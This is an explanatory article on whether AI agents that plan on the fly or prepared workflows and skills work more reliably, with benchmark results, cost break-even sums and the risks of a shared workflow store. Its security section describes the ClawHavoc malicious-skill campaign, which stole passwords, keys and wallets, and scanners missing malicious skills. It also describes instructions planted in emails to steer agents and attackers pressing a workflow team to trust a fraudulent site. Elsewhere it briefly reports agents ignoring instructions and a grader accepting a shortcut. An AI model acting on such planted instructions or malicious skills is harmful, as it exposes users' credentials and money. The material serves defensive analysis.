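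Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools by their consequences, using a set that deliberately included difficult cases. When a rule banned a whole category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were stopped or sent to the user from 4% to 7%. Tools that the model confidently misclassified still got through, so a personal agent would also need a spending limit or a delay as a backup.

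## Do workflows prepared in advance succeed more often?

In the two most direct comparisons, both from 2026, workflows prepared in advance succeeded more often than agents planning on the fly. Each tested the same model on the same tasks with and without a workflow, unlike the repeated-run benchmarks described earlier. But the researchers were testing their own systems and knew beforehand what kinds of task to prepare for. Fixed workflows sometimes did worse than agents planning on the fly when a task needed something the preparation had left out.

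### From a free agent to a fixed script

The designs differ in how much somebody settles before the request arrives. For the errand of copying meeting times from emails into a calendar, the range looks like this:

| Design | Settled in advance | What can still vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | The tools and some general instructions | The searches, their order, the reading of each date, the changes made and the stopping point |
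| Agent with a skill | Written advice, such as "look for duplicates before adding an event" | The same things, though usually less, and whether the agent follows the advice |
| Program with model calls | The steps and their order, with a model used only to extract dates | The extracted dates and anything that depends on them |
| Fixed script | Everything, including the format in which a date must appear | Nothing, as long as the emails and the calendar are the same |

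A fixed script runs the same way every time, but it would miss a meeting set for "the day after Bob gets back". The booking button described earlier is another program that includes calls to a model.

Even similar requests may need different designs. Geambasu and colleagues suggest that a calendar agent could use a flexible workflow to move a meeting with one colleague and a stricter one to invite the whole company to an event. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on customs codes, makes the usual case that fixed stages reduce variation, simplify debugging and control costs, but only for tasks whose stages are stable and known in advance.

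### How a successful run becomes a program

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and the University of Southern California, tests programs that include model calls. Its example is an analyst who keeps a workbook of rental listings with one sheet per city. Every Monday he asks an agent to "update LA rentals and flag scams". The agent works out that "LA" means the Los Angeles sheet, merges in the new listings, flags those that ask for money before a visit, and summarises the changes. The analyst corrects the result until he is happy with it, but a plain agent would start from scratch the next Monday.

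FlashScript is a set of guidelines for turning such a run into a program. The agent's actions become code. Values that belonged to that one run, such as the city, become parameters. Decisions that need judgement become typed model calls, written `llm<T>`, where T is the type of answer the program will accept. In simplified pseudocode, the rental program looks something like this:

```
update_rentals(city):
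    sheet = SHEETS.get(city)              # names seen in the first run
    if sheet is missing:
        sheet = llm<sheet name>(city, all sheet names)
    old = read(sheet)
    new = merge(old, fetch_listings(sheet))
    for listing in new:
        listing.scam = llm<yes or no>(listing)
    write(sheet, new)
    return llm<text>(differences between old and new)
```

The call for the sheet name turns loose wording into an exact value. The call that checks for scams makes a judgement that is hard to write as a rule, and the last call describes the computed changes in words. Sabouri and colleagues call these the input, computation and output layers. If the scam check is wrong, one listing gets the wrong flag, but the program still updates the same sheet in the same way.

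They use three techniques to reduce the number of model calls:

- Caching keeps a value from the original run, such as the sheet name, and calls the model only if a check shows that the value doesn't apply.
- Codifying replaces a judgement with a rule, for instance a text pattern that finds requests to pay through Venmo or Zelle before a visit.
- Clubbing puts several independent questions into one call.

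Codifying makes the program cheaper and more consistent, but it can also make it easier to evade. A scammer who asks for a bank transfer would get past a pattern that includes only Venmo and Zelle.

In a small trial with the rental workbook, an agent with a skill completed the same job for New York, but over three runs it varied in how it named new columns and marked listings that had disappeared. It averaged 38 seconds and 42,000 tokens per run. The program produced identical sheets each time in 6.7 seconds, using 6,700 tokens.

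Other projects set stricter limits on what may become code. Under the instructions in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026), a program may make a decision only by repeating a test that the recorded run applied to the same data. Otherwise the program returns the candidates and a model chooses. The system in *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) keeps code only after validating it, and leaves the step to the agent if no version passes.

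### Twelve templates, three runs each

The main test used WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks built from 69 templates with ten versions of each. Sabouri and colleagues chose the 12 analytics templates, which give 120 tasks. One version asks for a line chart of engaged users if the number is more than 10% lower than on 24 November. Others change the metric, the date or the threshold. The experiment went like this:

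1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted every task three times as a plain agent.
2. WorkBench's grader picked the best run for each template.
3. Claude Code, running the much stronger Opus 5.5, wrote a skill from that run. It also wrote a program from the same run, the template and the descriptions of the tools.
4. Haiku attempted every task three times with the skill. The researchers also ran each program three times per task, with Haiku answering its model calls.

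| | Plain agent | Agent with skill | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Tasks correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Repeat runs with the same outcome as the first | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Input tokens | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Running time | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

On single requests, the skill closed most of the accuracy gap between the plain agent and the program. The program's larger advantage was that it needed about 70 times fewer input tokens than the agent with the skill. On the 108 versions that nobody had used to write a skill or program, the program was always correct, the agent with the skill was correct 96% of the time, and the plain agent was correct 90% of the time.

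The gap was far wider when one prompt contained several requests. Sabouri and colleagues combined up to ten, and the skill-guided agent's accuracy fell to about 23%, while the programs stayed correct in every run. If ten requests each had an independent 97% chance of success, all ten would succeed 74% of the time, so accumulated small errors can't explain the drop. The agent had received the skills for all the requests at once and seemed to mix them up. It drew charts the user hadn't requested and left out some requested ones. On prompts with ten requests, its later runs matched the outcome of the first only 10% of the time.

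A skill can also preserve a mistake from the run it was built on. One template asks for a comparison based on the percentage growth of a metric, but in that run the agent compared sums instead. Both methods gave the same answer in that case, so the grader accepted the run and the mistake became part of the skill. Accuracy on this template was 67% with the skill and 87% without it.

The program for the same template avoided the shortcut because FlashScript's instructions made Opus 5.5 write a plan first, and the planning exposed the error. But Opus could also see the template when it wrote the program, whereas it apparently wrote the skill from the run alone. A skill written with the same information might have avoided the shortcut too.

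The perfect score comes from only 12 programs. Running each one three times adds little evidence because the code is mostly fixed, and the ten versions of each template are very similar. A method that produced a faulty program one time in five would still produce 12 good ones in a row about 7% of the time. Sabouri and colleagues left out WorkBench's other categories because most of those tasks change a single record, which leaves little room for runs to differ. The programs' advantage would probably be smaller on those tasks.

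All the runs used Haiku, so the experiment doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would have done as a plain agent. Part of the program's success may come from a strong model thinking once for a weak one. That could be a very good way to save money, but it is little evidence of how reliably the strong model plans on the fly.

The researchers could also write rules for every judgement the analytics tasks required. In the finished programs, the model only interpreted requests and worded replies. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks rarely include vague terms such as "suspicious" and plan to build one that does.

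### Making a written procedure explicit

Many organisations have no successful run to start from but do have a procedure written in plain English. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a Purdue University system that turns such a procedure into a workflow.

Xu and colleagues' main example is a patient referral in which an agent has to choose between a complex-care programme and one for chronic disease. The procedure calls for complex care if the patient has a high risk score *or* has recently needed acute care. In one failure they describe, the agent reads the "or" as "and", so it would refuse complex care to a patient who has just had a heart-failure crisis but has a moderate risk score. In another, the agent follows the doctor's request for chronic care and overlooks the evidence of the recent crisis, although both are in its context.

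ARTIC names each intermediate result, called an artifact, and every step declares which artifacts it reads and writes. In the referral workflow, one step computes the risk score. The step that checks for complex care receives only that score and the record of recent care, not the doctor's message, which could distract the agent. Another step covers chronic care. Ordinary Python code handles the branches between steps, so the agent no longer has to remember that the rule contains an "or".

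The workflow language has only four kinds of statement: an instruction for an agent, a sequence, a branch and a loop. ARTIC uses this structure to estimate how much text a single agent would have to handle if it received a whole passage of the procedure at once. If C(S) is the estimate for a passage S, c(p) is the text needed to test a condition p, and k is the expected number of repetitions, then:

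C(S₁; S₂) = C(S₁) + C(S₂)

C(if p then S₁ else S₂) = max(c(p), C(S₁), C(S₂))

C(while p do S) = k × C(S)

Two jobs of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens count as 8,000 if the agent must do both, but as 5,000 if it does only one of them. Ten repetitions of the smaller job count as 30,000. ARTIC splits instructions that score too high, contain many branches, or produce a lot of information the agent would still need after the harness shortens the context.

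A model drafts the workflow, so ARTIC has to check that the draft still matches the original procedure:

1. Ordinary code checks that every artifact exists on every path that leads to a step that reads it. Suppose the procedure fetches the medical record only for high-risk patients, but a later step uses it for everyone. The check fails, and the model has to revise the draft.
2. Models compare the draft with the original a small piece at a time, because they judge short passages more reliably than whole procedures.
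3. ARTIC extracts the conditions from the text and invents test cases, including some where changing one condition changes the outcome. Models then make dry runs, in which they work through each case with the original text and separately with the draft.

If the two versions give different outcomes, the disagreement goes back to the drafting model. In one case, the draft checked that a referral message existed but not who had sent it. A dry run exposed the mistake because the two versions gave different outcomes for a message from someone who wasn't entitled to refer patients. But in a dry run, a model only predicts what would happen, without executing anything. If it misreads an "or" in the same way in both versions, the outcomes will agree.

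### What ARTIC gained, and where it lost

Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 domains, including customer service, dangerous goods and video annotation. They compared it with the original text, a version of the text that a model had rewritten more clearly as a skill, and a Python program that a coding agent wrote directly from the text. The figures are the average percentages of cases resolved:

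| Form of the procedure | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 46% | 60% |
| Rewritten text | 66% | 46% | 76% |
| Python program with model calls | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| ARTIC workflow | 85% | 82% | 85% |

ARTIC's average gain over the original text is 28 percentage points. Almost half of GPT-OSS-120B's improvement comes from two domains, order fulfilment and patient intake, where it resolved 0% and 9% of cases when working from the original text. The other two models resolved between 85% and 94% of cases from the same text, so a weakness specific to GPT-OSS-120B probably explains its failures there better than free planning does.

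The evidence on repeated runs is narrower because it comes only from the medical domain, which has 25 cases. About 72% of cases (roughly 18) passed all ten runs with ARTIC, compared with 16% (roughly four) with the original text. ARTIC's gain in single runs was also larger than average in this domain, so the difference over ten runs might be smaller elsewhere.

The choice of model also mattered less with ARTIC. Across six models, success on the medical cases ranged from 28% to 60% with the text and from 72% to 88% with the compiled workflow. A company that tests its workflow on one model and later switches to a cheaper one would therefore see less change in its success rate.

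ARTIC did worse than the original text on warehouse inspection with all three models in the main comparison. Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of those cases from the text and 50% with ARTIC. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to cases that depend on the model's judgement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 judged most of them correctly from the plain text. ARTIC and the direct Python program both scored exactly 50% with every model, so the fixed steps may have contained the same misunderstanding each time.

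The direct program shows more clearly how a fixed procedure can hurt performance. It resolved 8% to 12% of the medical cases, while agents with the original text resolved 36% to 48%. But the program slightly outperformed ARTIC in simpler domains, where matching keywords was often enough. Two earlier tools for converting text into workflows averaged only 0% and 32% overall with GLM-4.7-Flash, and one of them often failed to produce a workflow that would run.

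### Skills on stronger models

The FlashScript and ARTIC experiments mostly used small or inexpensive models to carry out the tasks. Tests of skills have included stronger models, although a skill leaves the agent free to choose its own actions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. Skills written or selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

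On three of these combinations, the agent also tried writing its own skill before starting the task:

| Harness and model | No skill | Change with a curated skill | Change with a self-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

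Recordings of the runs suggest several reasons for the losses. Agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had just written, put effort into writing skills instead of doing the task, or followed confident advice that was wrong. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote these skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. Such a skill is another plan made on the fly, and its failure doesn't show that a model couldn't write a good skill with more time and a few test cases. The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives results from an earlier version of SkillsBench in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average.

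The gain from curated skills may be somewhat inflated, because SkillsBench excluded tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. Some of the gain may also come from the added text itself, since the experiment didn't compare skills with other text of the same length. Agents did worse with a curated skill on 13 of the 87 remaining tasks. The skill might prescribe an unnecessarily heavy method, replace a better one the agent would have used, or direct the agent to a program it couldn't debug. Short and standard-length skills raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, respectively, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7.

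Even with a strong model, repeated revision can make a skill worse. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests code written in a specialised language for business software. Opus 4.8 solved 33% of the tasks without a skill, and 28%, 14% and 37% with three versions of one. All three versions raised the share of its code that compiled from 64% to at least 86%, but compiling evidently didn't ensure that the code did the right thing.

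Turning a skill into a program makes an agent follow it much more closely. In *SIGIL* (2026), Opus 5 translated skills into programs, and four other models ran them. Measured adherence to the skill was 100% with the programs and between 26.2% and 54.0% with the original text. However, a program that implements a skill perfectly will also implement any bad advice in it.

### When the prepared steps don't fit

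A workflow can handle only the situations its makers foresaw or recorded. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) built a workflow from three recorded runs in which an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo. The agent found the other person in Venmo's friend list in two runs and had to look in the phone's contacts in the other.

El Yadouni and Li then built the workflow from two runs at a time and tested it on the one left out. It passed all seven tests whenever the two source runs included both ways of finding a person. When both had used the friend list, the workflow had no instruction to look in the phone, so it stopped and asked for help, passing one test out of seven. Overall it passed 15 of 21. Stopping is a good way to fail when money is involved, but the original free agent had completed the same request.

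The recordings can also mislead whoever builds the workflow, because they show only the path the agent took, and other paths may have worked as well or better. El Yadouni and Li first thought that both ways of finding a person were necessary, but later tests showed that a workflow using only the phone's contacts would have handled all three requests.

Some recordings don't show what the workflow should do. In another set, an agent used a to-do list to change a playlist, but the logs didn't show whether it had added the songs or removed them, so the compiler sensibly refused to produce a workflow. These are two case studies, and El Yadouni and Li had to translate the Venmo workflow into executable calls by hand, so the results only illustrate the problem.

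*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial team's agent that reads research papers and proposes improvements to recommender systems. Engineers originally fixed the order in which it read, checked and repaired its proposals. New methods and business requirements kept forcing them to add branches to the code, so the team let the agent choose what to read and fix. The harness still controls permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery. With this freedom, the agent could keep reading without ever proposing anything, or reopen the whole investigation after a small comment. The team now makes it submit a complete proposal first and then deal only with the problem that prevents approval.

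A robot experiment had similarly mixed results. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) moved an agent from a robot that handles objects on a table to one that inspects crops. They mostly had to rewrite the prompt and connect the new robot's functions. But the agent, which ran on OpenAI's older o3 model, sometimes behaved inefficiently, ignored instructions, and was very sensitive to the prompt's wording.

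Fixed sequences have also outperformed free agents at open-ended work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Agentless, an earlier system that repaired software by finding the fault, fixing it and validating the fix, always in that order. It did better than agents that planned as they went. Today's main coding products let the agent plan as it goes, so Agentless's advantage may have depended on the weaker models of the time.

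Geambasu and colleagues describe several options for an agent when no workflow fits a request. It could refuse, or wait while somebody builds a workflow. It could improvise while the new workflow is being built, which leaves the current user with the same risks as before. Or it could chain existing workflows, though nobody may have tested the combination. The ten-part prompts in FlashScript are encouraging on this point, but their parts were independent, so an error in one couldn't affect the next.

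The agent also has to recognise whether a workflow fits. A request to "book somewhere near the hotel Bob recommended" closely resembles the task the booking workflow handles, but running that workflow would book the wrong hotel. El Yadouni and Li note that an agent that misses a match just does an ordinary run, whereas one that makes a false match may carry out the wrong procedure. They didn't measure how often their system gets this right. Sabouri and colleagues plan to have a model check which parts of a new request a program covers, but they haven't tested that yet.

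### More preparation or less freedom

Compared with a plain agent, a prepared workflow differs in two ways. Somebody has put more thought into the task, and the agent has fewer choices while it runs. Some of the experiments change mainly one of these:

| What changed | Experiment | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| More preparation, same freedom | Curated skills in SkillsBench | +17 points |
| More preparation, same freedom | Rewritten text in the ARTIC tests | +7 points |
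| Less freedom, little preparation | Direct Python programs in the ARTIC tests | +17 points overall, but −31 on medical cases |
| Less freedom, little preparation | First FlashScript programs written from a run | 88%, about the same as the plain agent's 89% |
| Both | ARTIC workflows | +28 points |
| Both | Final FlashScript programs | +11 points |

These figures come from different tasks and models, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that fixing the steps and preparing them in advance can both help. Fixing the steps makes a result repeatable, even when it is wrong, and preparation makes that result more likely to be right. In the ARTIC experiments, a version of the system without the checks on the translation did 16 points worse than the full version.

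FlashScript's development is more direct evidence for testing than its final score is. Opus's first programs were 96% accurate when written from only a template and 88% accurate when written from only a run, and they failed on reworded requests and unusual cases. Sabouri and colleagues then changed the instructions so that the model had to plan before writing code, turn decisions into rules and put its model calls in suitable places, and accuracy reached 100%. They presumably made these changes after seeing failures on the same benchmark, so the 100% probably overstates accuracy on new kinds of task. But finding and removing failures is also what Geambasu and colleagues say on-the-fly agents skip.

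Neither experiment included a staged release or tested the finished workflows against attacks, so the results provide no evidence about security. A closer test would have a leading model write a script for each request, and compare running it immediately with running it after a day of tests and repairs. It would also need some requests that no one had prepared for.

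## When does preparing a workflow pay, and what new risks does it bring?

Spending a day testing and repairing a workflow makes little sense for a task that nobody will repeat. It may make sense if thousands of people need the same task done, or if a single failure would do enough damage to justify the day's work. Geambasu and colleagues propose an AI Workflow Store, a shared collection of tested workflows that any user's agent could run, so that the work of preparing each one benefits many users.

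### How the store would work

The store is only a proposal so far. It has three layers:

1. A team of software-engineering agents builds the workflows. It works out the requirements, compares designs, tests and attacks the candidates, and releases them in stages.
2. A repository holds the finished workflows. The team continues to maintain them there, for example by merging duplicates.
3. A local agent takes the user's request, looks for a workflow that fits, and runs it with the user's details.

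Suppose that the store has nothing suitable for the first person who asks to book Bob's Airbnb. The local agent passes the request on, and the team builds a more general workflow that securely connects a recommendation in a message to a booking site. The same workflow could then handle "book the hotel that Alice recommended over WhatsApp". The team does the laborious engineering only once for each new kind of task. After that, each request of that kind only needs to be matched to the workflow, which takes little work.

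People would still take part. Expert developers could review a workflow before it enters the repository, and the users who asked for it could explain what they meant. The team could also pool similar requests and start work only when it had enough detail.

A simpler version of the first layer already exists. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a short function inside a ready-made template. The code then goes through a security scan, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison of its output with known correct answers. If the code fails, the model tries again with the error report. None of these checks compares rival designs or tries the code on a few users first.

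### When nothing in the store fits

The local agent's options for an unfamiliar request differ in what they offer this user and later ones:

| Choice | What this user gets | What later users get |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Wait for a new workflow | A tested workflow, after a delay | The same workflow at once |
| Plan on the fly and order a workflow | An immediate but untested run | A tested workflow |
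| Chain existing workflows | An untested combination of tested parts | The same, unless the team tests the chain |

The user's wait depends on how much engineering the team does. Xu and colleagues report that their compiler, ARTIC, took a median of under five minutes to turn a written procedure into a workflow, at an average cost of under $3. Many people would accept a five-minute wait before an agent invites a whole company to an event. But a staged release, which ARTIC doesn't include, could take weeks, and the room for the event may no longer be available by then.

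For most errands, the practical choice is therefore to plan on the fly now and prepare a workflow for next time. The harness can reduce the risk to the first user. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft's Azure Networking that takes roughly this approach. An agent investigates each new kind of network incident on the fly. It can read whatever it needs, but it pauses for a person's approval before changing anything. If it succeeds, software turns the recording of the run into a template for the next incident of that kind.

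Chaining workflows brings back the integration bugs that the store is meant to prevent. Suppose one workflow extracts the dates of a stay from a message and another books rooms. The first uses the last night as the end date, but the second treats the end date as the morning of departure. Both pass their own tests, but together they book one night too few.

The team can't test every combination in advance. A store with 100 workflows has 9,900 ordered pairs of different workflows and 970,200 ordered sequences of three. Geambasu and colleagues accept that chaining workflows weakens reliability, but expect it to work better than chaining basic tools, because each workflow packages a longer series of tested steps. That seems reasonable, since a request split into two workflows has only one untested join. The team could also test the chains people use most.

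### How many uses repay the work

Preparing a workflow pays for itself after N uses if

F < N × (s + Δp × L),

where F is the cost of preparing it, s is the saving on each run, Δp is the fall in the failure rate, and L is the cost of a failure.

Suppose a workflow costs $50 to prepare, saves $0.02 per run, and fails 11 percentage points less often than a plain agent, and each failure costs $1. The prices are invented, but the 11 points match the difference Sabouri and colleagues found between their programs and a plain agent on office tasks. Each run then saves an average of $0.02 + 0.11 × $1 = $0.13, so the workflow pays for itself after about 385 runs.

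The next table varies the cost of a failure and the reduction in the failure rate. The last column replaces the invented $50 with $3, roughly what ARTIC's workflows cost before any staged release or upkeep.

| Cost of a failure | Fall in failure rate | Uses to repay $50 | Uses to repay $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | 2,500 | 150 |
| $1 | 11 points | 385 | 24 |
| $1 | 1 point | 1,667 | 100 |
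| $100 | 11 points | 5 | 1 |
| $100 | 1 point | 50 | 3 |

If a failure costs $1, someone who runs the errand once a week would need more than seven years to recover the $50. A thousand such users would together recover it in three days, so it makes sense to share workflows. If a failure costs $100, as a wrong hotel booking easily might, a single user would on average recover the $50 within five uses and could sensibly pay for the work. But the workflow would prevent only about half a failure over those five uses, so many users would pay the $50 and see no benefit by then.

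A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably gain less than 11 points from a workflow, because it would fail less often as a plain agent. If the workflow does worse than the agent, as ARTIC's did on warehouse inspection, each use adds to the loss unless the saving per run outweighs the extra failures.

Trooskens and colleagues publish their own break-even formula, which divides the tokens needed to write the code by the tokens saved on each request. On a benchmark where the job is to choose the right function and fill in its arguments, writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and the savings made up for that after about 17 requests. The formula counts only tokens, so it leaves out people's time and the consequences of failures, although the finished code failed to complete 4% of the tasks. Most of the lead authors work at the company XY.AI Labs, and they aim the method at high-volume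 business processes, where 17 requests may arrive within minutes.

### How often requests repeat

Geambasu and colleagues assume that requests are much less unusual than they look, and that many users want the same thing with different details. There is little evidence that this holds for personal agents. The available studies cover one company's network, simple voice-assistant commands, benchmarks, and downloads of skills.

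Malik's study is the strongest evidence of reuse in daily work. The Azure system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, and at first an agent planned the response to nearly all of them. Eight months later, fixed workflows with no model calls handled about 45% of runs, workflows with some model calls about 30%, and the agent the remaining 25%. Agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%, while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

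One Microsoft author reported these figures for his own system, with no comparison group, so part of the saving may have other causes. Network faults probably also repeat more often than personal errands, because the same kinds of equipment fail in the same ways. Malik expects smaller benefits where most incidents are new.

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) puts the share of identical or similar requests to personal assistants at about 30%. The figure draws partly on earlier research into reusing chatbots' answers, and the paper first appeared in Chinese in 2024, before today's agents. The paper's test set was far more repetitive. Going by the reported results, about 98% of its 2,644 requests could reuse an earlier plan. Many were commands such as asking for flight times or playing a poem, so they are weak evidence about errands that span several services.

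Their system, AgentReuse, shows why the count depends on what "similar" means. It removes the cities and date from "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow" and compares the rest with earlier requests of the same type. A request for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai then matches. The agent can reuse the old plan with the new cities and date because both requests need the same steps, even though their answers differ.

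*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and reuses a stored plan when the keywords match exactly. Of 100 questions about companies' finances, 46 matched a stored plan. The share was only 14% over the first fifth of the questions, because the store started empty. The researchers also found that tasks rarely recur in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions range from dialogue in a video to sales figures. Neither result shows how often real users repeat themselves, because a benchmark's makers choose how varied its questions are.

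People do seem to want agents to repeat some tasks. In *ReUseIt* (2025), a small study of web agents, participants said they would want to reuse workflows for flight booking, job hunting and price searches. They were willing to put effort into improving a workflow if their corrections carried over to later runs.

Downloads of shared skills give a rough idea of how demand is spread across workflows. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills in June on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. The most popular tenth had received 47% of all downloads, so a store could serve much of the demand with a fairly small share of its workflows. The median skill had 515 downloads, more than the 385 uses in the example above. But downloads don't measure use directly, because some people never run what they download, others run it every day, and attackers have inflated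 the counts of some skills.

Reusing a plan also differs from preparing a workflow. AgentReuse and Zhang's system store plans mainly to save time and money. An agent made those plans on the fly, and although each has run before, nobody has looked for the cases in which it fails.

### Broad workflows and wrong matches

A team can recoup the effort of preparing a workflow sooner by making it handle more kinds of requests, but each extension needs more tests. A workflow that reads recommendations from three messaging services and books through four sites has 12 combinations to check, and a fifth site adds three more. Leaving more decisions to a model also lets a workflow handle more kinds of requests but, as Sabouri and colleagues explain, makes the results less consistent. A broader workflow can still keep some safeguards. Geambasu and colleagues point out that a general hotel workflow might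 accept several booking companies and still be unable to delete a file.

The local agent also needs a way to check whether a request falls within a workflow's tested range. Geambasu and colleagues suggest attaching a description of that range to each workflow. They also suggest choosing the workflow based on the user's own words before the agent reads any emails, so that an instruction planted in an email can't affect the choice. They still expect matching a request to a workflow to be harder than choosing a tool, because a store may contain many overlapping workflows.

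In AgentReuse's test, 99.3% of its matches were right, but nearly every request had a suitable earlier plan. The reported scores imply that only about 54 requests had none, and that AgentReuse wrongly matched about 17 of them. A store will often receive requests that nobody has prepared for, especially when it is new, so its designers should measure how often the agent recognises that no stored plan fits.

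When the system in Zhang's experiments also accepted keywords that were merely similar, it reused plans for 64% of questions instead of 46%. The cost of 100 questions fell from $1.86 to $0.93, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%. The looser rule therefore saved about 11 cents for every extra wrong answer, which is too little to be worthwhile for almost any errand that involves money.

Wrong matches also raise the break-even point. Suppose the local agent runs an unsuitable workflow in 10% of uses and each mistake adds a failure costing $1. The 11-point improvement then shrinks to one point, and the $50 workflow pays for itself after 1,667 uses instead of 385.

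### Keeping a workflow working

Workflows depend on other companies' software, which can change without warning. In Malik's system, a firmware update altered the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system detected the failure and returned the workflow to an earlier form, in which a model interpreted the output. After a series of clean runs with the new format, the workflow went back to fixed code.

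This kind of automatic recovery works only when the failure is visible. If a booking site switched the order of day and month in its dates, a fixed workflow might book 5 April instead of 4 May and receive an ordinary confirmation. An agent that reads the page each time might notice the new format. The team could catch the change with regular test bookings, if the site offered a safe way to make them.

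Upkeep adds to the cost for as long as the workflow stays in use. If upkeep costs $10 a month, a workflow worth $0.13 per use needs 77 uses a month to cover it. At 100 uses a month, recovering the $50 preparation cost would take nearly 17 months, compared with about four months if upkeep were free. Rarely used workflows may therefore be worth deleting even though they have already been paid for.

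A team also needs a rule for when a workflow is ready. By default, Malik's system requires ten successful runs before it replaces free planning with fixed steps that include model calls, and 50 more before it removes the model. The first ten runs must have no safety violations, and a person reviews the final code. A workflow that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, but only an 8% chance of passing fifty. One that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing fifty. The system generates its tests from successful runs, so the tests may miss situations that didn't occur in those runs.

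Many shared skills appear to get little upkeep. In June, only 41% of the skills on ClawHub had more than one version. But most of the skills were just a few months old, and some may not have needed a change.

### Malicious workflows in a shared store

An attacker who gets a harmful workflow into a shared store can reach everyone who uses it. In the ClawHavoc attack campaign, which Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026, skills on the public skill registry ClawHub installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, one of which had published 677 of them.

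The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings to rank higher. Publishing required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. Accounts weren't tied to verified identities, so the twelve looked like any other new publishers.

A few attackers can account for most of the malicious skills in a registry. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of 2,857 skills in which 335 of the 341 malicious ones came from the ClawHavoc campaign. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub, describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts. Removing one copy therefore does little unless the registry's operators also look for the others.

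ClawHub now checks skills with its own moderation system and with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. Another registry, Skills.sh, uses scanners from three outside providers. These checks miss many malicious skills. For *MalSkills* (2026), researchers scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already had security checks. The confirmed share is under 0.3%, but the researchers reviewed only the 620 skills that their tool had flagged, so the true share may be higher.

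Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners whose results ClawHub displays and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal caught 25%, and a program that searches the text for known warning signs caught 22%. The reviewers thought that about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a closer look.

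"Needs a closer look" covers much more than malware. The sample came from 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could still verify, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. They are still a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a skill is safe.

Users provide little extra protection. In June, 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment. Skills also became harder for outsiders to inspect during the study, because the public archive of skill files went offline and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

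The proposed store would be harder to poison in this way, because its own team would build the workflows and outsiders couldn't upload them. But Geambasu and colleagues warn that an attacker might trick the team into building a harmful one. For example, people who claim to want a hotel workflow could press for a fraudulent booking site to be added to the list of trusted sites. Reviewers would have to examine the requests as well as the code.

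Look-alikes could also do more damage in a store than in a registry, because the local agent chooses the workflow and the user may never learn which one it ran. A person browsing ClawHub at least sees a skill's name and publisher. The agent should therefore give little weight to popularity and check who approved the workflow.

A stored workflow gives defenders time to look for flaws, but an attacker can also study it for months and use any flaw they find against all its users. The store's team has the advantage only if it finds flaws early and local agents switch quickly to the corrected version.

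Attackers could also flood the team with fake requests. At $50 per workflow, building one for each of 10,000 requests would cost the store $500,000. Limiting the number of requests per account would help, but ClawHavoc shows how easily an attacker can open several accounts.

Finally, the store could leak what people ask for. If a request for an unusual workflow gets an immediate match, the person asking can infer that somebody has asked for it before. The workflow might also contain details from the original request, such as the name of a clinic. The team could reduce both problems by removing personal details and waiting until several unrelated users had made similar requests. Waiting would also make floods less effective, but people with rare requests might wait a very long time for a workflow. In the meantime, their agents would have to refuse or plan on the fly.
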